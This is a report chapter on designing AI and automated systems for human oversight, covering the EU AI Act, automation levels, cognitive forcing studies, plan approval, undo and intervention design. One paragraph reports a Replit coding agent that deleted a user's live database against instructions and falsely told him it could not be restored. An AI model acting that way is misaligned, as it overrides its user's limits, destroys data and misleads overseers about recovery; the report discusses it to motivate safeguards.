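Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids using AI to assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, although police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. It also prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Where police are allowed to use live facial recognition in public, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output. According to the act's introduction, AI may support judges, but a person must make the final decision.

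US law also addresses Parnas's concern about systems that have to work the first time. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section does not prohibit AI in the warning systems that inform the president, who would have only minutes to decide whether to believe a warning.

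## Which designs leave people in control?

Whether a person is in control of a system depends largely on how engineers design it, even when the law requires that person to make the final decision. Engineers often describe their goal as autonomy, which can mean the machine's autonomy or the user's.

### Autonomy for the machine and for the person

In *User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) take a person's autonomy to mean the ability to act on their own decisions, guided by their own reasons and goals. They describe a colleague, Jim, whose office had new video-conferencing equipment with no off switch for the camera or the microphone. Jim attached an index card that he could flip down over the lens and sewed a felt bag to cover the microphone. The equipment did very little by itself, so a machine can take control away from its user without being autonomous.

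In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed judging programs that act for a user partly by how well they support the user's autonomy. A program can undermine autonomy if it lacks a function the user needs or makes that function too complicated to use. It can also do so if it hides how it works, as when a mail filter deletes messages without showing its rules, or if its maker describes it falsely. Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted that some limits on users are justified. At a workshop they ran, a designer described software for training US Navy technicians to start a ship's steam plant. Students who tried different sequences came to understand the plant well, but the Navy wanted everyone to learn one procedure, partly because crews changed often and a fixed routine was more likely to work under stress.

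Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn warned in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992) that design can weaken people's sense of responsibility. Some systems reduce people to mechanical parts, for example by having them key in data without knowing what it is for. Others make the computer look like an agent with its own intentions. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Doctors might start by consulting it and end up following it almost automatically when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Friedman and Kahn held that a computer cannot be a moral agent, so the doctors would be giving up a responsibility that the program could not take on. Jaron Lanier's complaint in *My Problem with Agents* was more practical. He thought that calling a program autonomous made programmers lazy, because the program then "has the right to be quirky".

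A machine's autonomy also has two parts. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers directed them in detail. An AI agent with an office worker's passwords but a poor grasp of the job has the opposite combination. The table shows the problem Bradshaw and colleagues associate with each combination.

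| | Little freedom to direct itself | Much freedom to direct itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a lot of help** | Burden on the operators | Over-trust |
| **Needs little help** | Under-reliance | People do not understand it well enough |

Developers who make an agent more capable and give it proportionally more freedom still have to make sure people can see what it is doing and redirect it.

### Levels of automation

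In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. Above that, it acts first and may or may not tell the person afterwards. At the highest level, it ignores the person.

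Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such a scale to each of the four stages that Onnasch's team later used, from gathering information to carrying out an action, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. They advised designers to choose the level for each stage by its effect on people's workload, awareness and skills, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

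Suppose an AI system in a warehouse counts the stock, forecasts demand and works out what to reorder. Its designers have to choose what happens to each order it proposes. The system proposes 200 orders a day, of which 4 are wrong, spread evenly through the list. A clerk has five hours, takes two minutes to check an order, and recognises every wrong one she checks. If the system only advises, she also needs a minute to place each order herself.

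| Setting | Orders she checks | What happens to the others | Right orders placed that day | Wrong orders placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System advises | 100 | Nobody places them | 98 | 0 |
| System acts after approval | 150 | They wait | 147 | 0 |
| System acts unless vetoed | 150 | They go ahead | 196 | 1 |

Changing from approval to veto sends out 49 more correct orders on time but also lets one wrong order through. That is worth it for boxes of screws but probably not for dangerous drugs. If the clerk approves the last 50 orders without reading them, as tired people do with an agent's commands, approval gives the same result as veto. Approval protects the warehouse only if her employer accepts that some orders will wait.

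*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for leaving the last step to a person. When a computer found and identified targets but pilots controlled the weapon release, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This agrees with the finding that people cope worst with a breakdown when the automation has been choosing the action for them.

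Critics think such scales leave out cooperation. A US Defense Science Board task force recommended that the Defense Department stop debating definitions of levels, because a mission has many functions and the division of work in each can change from minute to minute. Bradshaw and colleagues add that designs cannot always be ranked, since a machine may be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness. They also object that a scale covers how a person and a machine divide work, but not how they can help each other do it. The warehouse clerk may know that a supplier's staff are about to strike. None of the three settings lets her enter this, so the system would keep proposing orders from that supplier and she would have to keep rejecting them.

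Jamieson and Skraaning report that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human-factors models were of little use for predicting performance. This is a good reason not to treat the levels as a development plan or a forecast. But designers still have to specify what a system will do when nobody responds to it, and the scale helps them do that.

### Showing the present state and the next action

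The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, recommends that an automated system keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. Information about intent would answer Wiener's question about what the system will do next. In the altitude-capture example, the display showed the captain only the name of the new mode. A message that the aircraft would not stop at 5,000 feet would have given him about 15 seconds to react.

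AI agents have the opposite problem, because they can produce more text about their work than anyone wants to read. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its running log hard to follow. The researchers then built Sidecar, an assistant in a panel beside the agent's chat. It reads the agent's log and lists decisions the agent made without instructions from the user. Sidecar cannot interfere with the agent's work, so users can safely try out ideas in it.

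Sixteen people used agents with and without Sidecar to build a web application and generate a video. With Sidecar, they spent less time on other things while waiting for the agent, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions. Their mental workload also rose, especially when Sidecar's suggestions were several steps ahead of the agent. Pu and colleagues did not test whether Sidecar helped anyone stop a harmful action. A list written by a second AI system may omit the decision that matters most.

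### Fewer modes, or modes that are harder to mistake

Designers can remove a mode or make it harder to confuse with another. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's display to show the rate of descent in four digits, so it no longer resembled an angle. The change was much cheaper than redesigning the autopilot, but it only helps a pilot who looks at the display.

A control can also let people feel which mode they are in. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (1992), Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested a text editor with one mode for typing and another for moving around the text. Changing modes with a foot pedal prevented more errors than an indicator on the screen did. A pedal that people had to hold down made the mode more obvious than one that locked in place, presumably because it is hard to forget a mode while holding it on with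 your foot. This works for brief modes that the user controls, but it wouldn't suit an autopilot mode that lasts for hours or changes by itself.

Removing modes also removes functions. The FAA standard cites research in which expert users coped with badly designed automation by using only part of it, especially when they were busy. Designers could remove functions that hardly anyone uses, but they would first have to check that none is essential in a rare emergency.

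### Making people think before they accept advice

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutrition of meals, most of them with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

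A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the tool's took no longer, but they were no better at recognising its mistakes. They were less likely to agree with the tool whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

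A system can also give people an explanation without a recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that people made better nutrition decisions when they received advice with an explanation, but learned nothing from it, even if they had made their own choice before seeing the advice. People who received only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves made better decisions and also learned. This design might help preserve the skills that operators need when the system fails. It would be a poor choice for an alarm, because the operator needs to know at once what to do.

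### Approving a plan before the agent acts

An agent can submit its whole plan for approval instead of asking about every command. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use such agents for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit-card bills. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary, but people easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

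Approving one plan takes less attention than approving fifty separate actions, and the user can still easily change the goal at that stage. But a plan leaves out details. "Remove processes that are no longer needed" sounds reasonable, and an engineer might approve it without learning that the agent would include two thousand pods. A plan gives better protection if it also sets limits, such as which computers the agent may touch, and if separate software blocks any action outside them. The agent must then ask for approval whenever it needs to exceed a limit, which slows the work if the limits are too narrow.

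### Actions that people can reverse

People can often judge an action more easily by seeing its result than by reading a description of it beforehand. Shishir Patil and colleagues argued this in *GoEX* (2024) and proposed that systems running AI agents should be able to undo actions and limit the damage from those they cannot undo. If an action is reversible, an operator can respond after it happens, as long as nobody has relied on the result yet.

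In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Operators therefore need a record, independent of the agent's account, of what they can reverse, and they should practise restoring the system before they have to.

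Undo also requires a record of what the system changed. A participant at Friedman and Nissenbaum's workshop complained about Macintosh installation programs that added, moved and deleted files without listing them, so users could not fully remove the software later. Keeping copies takes storage, and restoring an old copy can erase good work done since. Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing a secret. Before others, such as sending an email or a payment, the system can wait a few minutes so that the user can cancel, but both undo and delay depend on someone noticing the mistake.

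### Wording that does not suggest a person

Freire and colleagues list names, voices, faces, emotional language and the word "I" among the features that developers use to make a system seem human. Removing these features should make people less likely to see a mind in the system. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested voice and the word "I" with 2,165 Americans and a simulated language model. People who both heard and read its answers saw it as more human and rated its information as more accurate than people who only read them. Using "I" instead of "the system" raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk on only one of the topics tested. This suggests that removing a voice would have more effect than changing a pronoun.

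Wording that sounds human can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A designer who removed every "I" might lose a useful warning. It would be better to test whether the wording helps people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones.

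### Intervening without switching everything off

Most of these measures help people decide whether to intervene, but people may still have no suitable way to do it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need something between letting a system run and stopping it completely. He uses "intervention" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a temporary, exceptional change to what an automated system does. The system stays active in the background and resumes afterwards.

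Herrmann gives the example of a truck's automatic brake, which may slow the truck unnecessarily when a car joins the road just in front of it. Some drivers switch the brake off where this happens and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brake for a set time and then signals that the brake is working again. He says that if drivers press the button at every junction, the manufacturer should change the brake permanently. He calls this reconfiguration and wants people to decide on it separately, because it affects everyone who uses the system.

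Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort, which he thinks depends mostly on how much planning they require.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a while | Stops automatic parking until some children have passed | Deciding when to resume |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one result | Steers past a construction site | Mostly familiar routines |
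| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Stops the warehouse system from treating certain goods as urgent | Anticipating what the change will do |
| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Raises the threshold of a pump alarm to find out whether the warning was justified | Watching the result and adjusting the plan |
| 5 | Changes how the system will act in future cases | Delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties | Planning without immediate feedback |
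| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Postpones several household appliances until there is solar power again | Foreseeing side effects |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. Their order looks doubtful when people have little time. Suddenly having to steer past an obstacle is at level 2, but a driver may find it harder than lowering the car's speed limit, which is at level 3. The levels are more convincing for office decisions, where people have time to plan and the hard part is predicting consequences.

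Automatic resumption has risks too. The situation that made someone intervene may not be over when the time runs out, and the system may resume too abruptly, as the flight computer did after the late descent. Herrmann requires the system to show clearly when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control, and to let people undo its effects. He would also allow a system to end an intervention it calculates to be dangerous. The FAA standard is stricter and would let automation overrule its user only when there is too little time for a person to decide.

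A button also doesn't help employees who are afraid to press it. Herrmann points out that many workers will reject an AI system's maintenance order only if their organisation protects or encourages them when they do. He says he knows of no complete intervention interface, only isolated examples such as a coffee machine knob that changes the strength of a single cup. Intervention is difficult to study in experiments because the situations that call for it are rare and hard to predict.

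### Oversight beyond the person at the screen

In the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, the person at the screen is only one part of oversight. The framework separates the task, such as reading a brain scan with an AI tool, from three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a report. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many reports and may retrain the tool. In the compliance layer, an officer checks the tool against the law and contracts. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effects. They can also pass a problem to another layer.

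According to the framework, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly to monitor a system successfully. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is practical in the situation. At Dalmellington, the subpostmistress lacked the information to interpret the extra transfers and the authority to change the code. Correcting the accounts was real-time oversight, but the problem seldom reached the systemic layer, where engineers could have repaired the program.

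Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form for organisations to fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the form showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. The form can therefore expose gaps in how oversight is assigned, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it suffer less harm. They also warn that real-time oversight may be impossible when many AI agents interact, so designers may have to limit what such agents can do before the agents start running.

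### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements for high-risk systems. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The supplier must build them in where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system to put in place.

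As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the design must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

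The July 2026 amendments postponed these requirements and the duty to appoint trained overseers, which will now apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

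The article goes further than many of the policies Green criticized, because it makes the supplier responsible for a design that people can oversee, rather than only requiring a person to be present. But it sets no minimum standard for how well that oversight must work. A supplier could warn users about automation bias in the manual and provide a large stop button without finding out whether anyone catches errors. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators will find it hard to test whether oversight meets the legal requirements. A regulator could start by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers, provided it also counts how many correct results they reject.

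When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. If each checker wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But two people comparing the same blurred photograph with the same face will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much closer to 20 per cent. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too, as in the hiring case. Hiding the first person's answer from the second and adding some known false matches would make both problems easier to detect.
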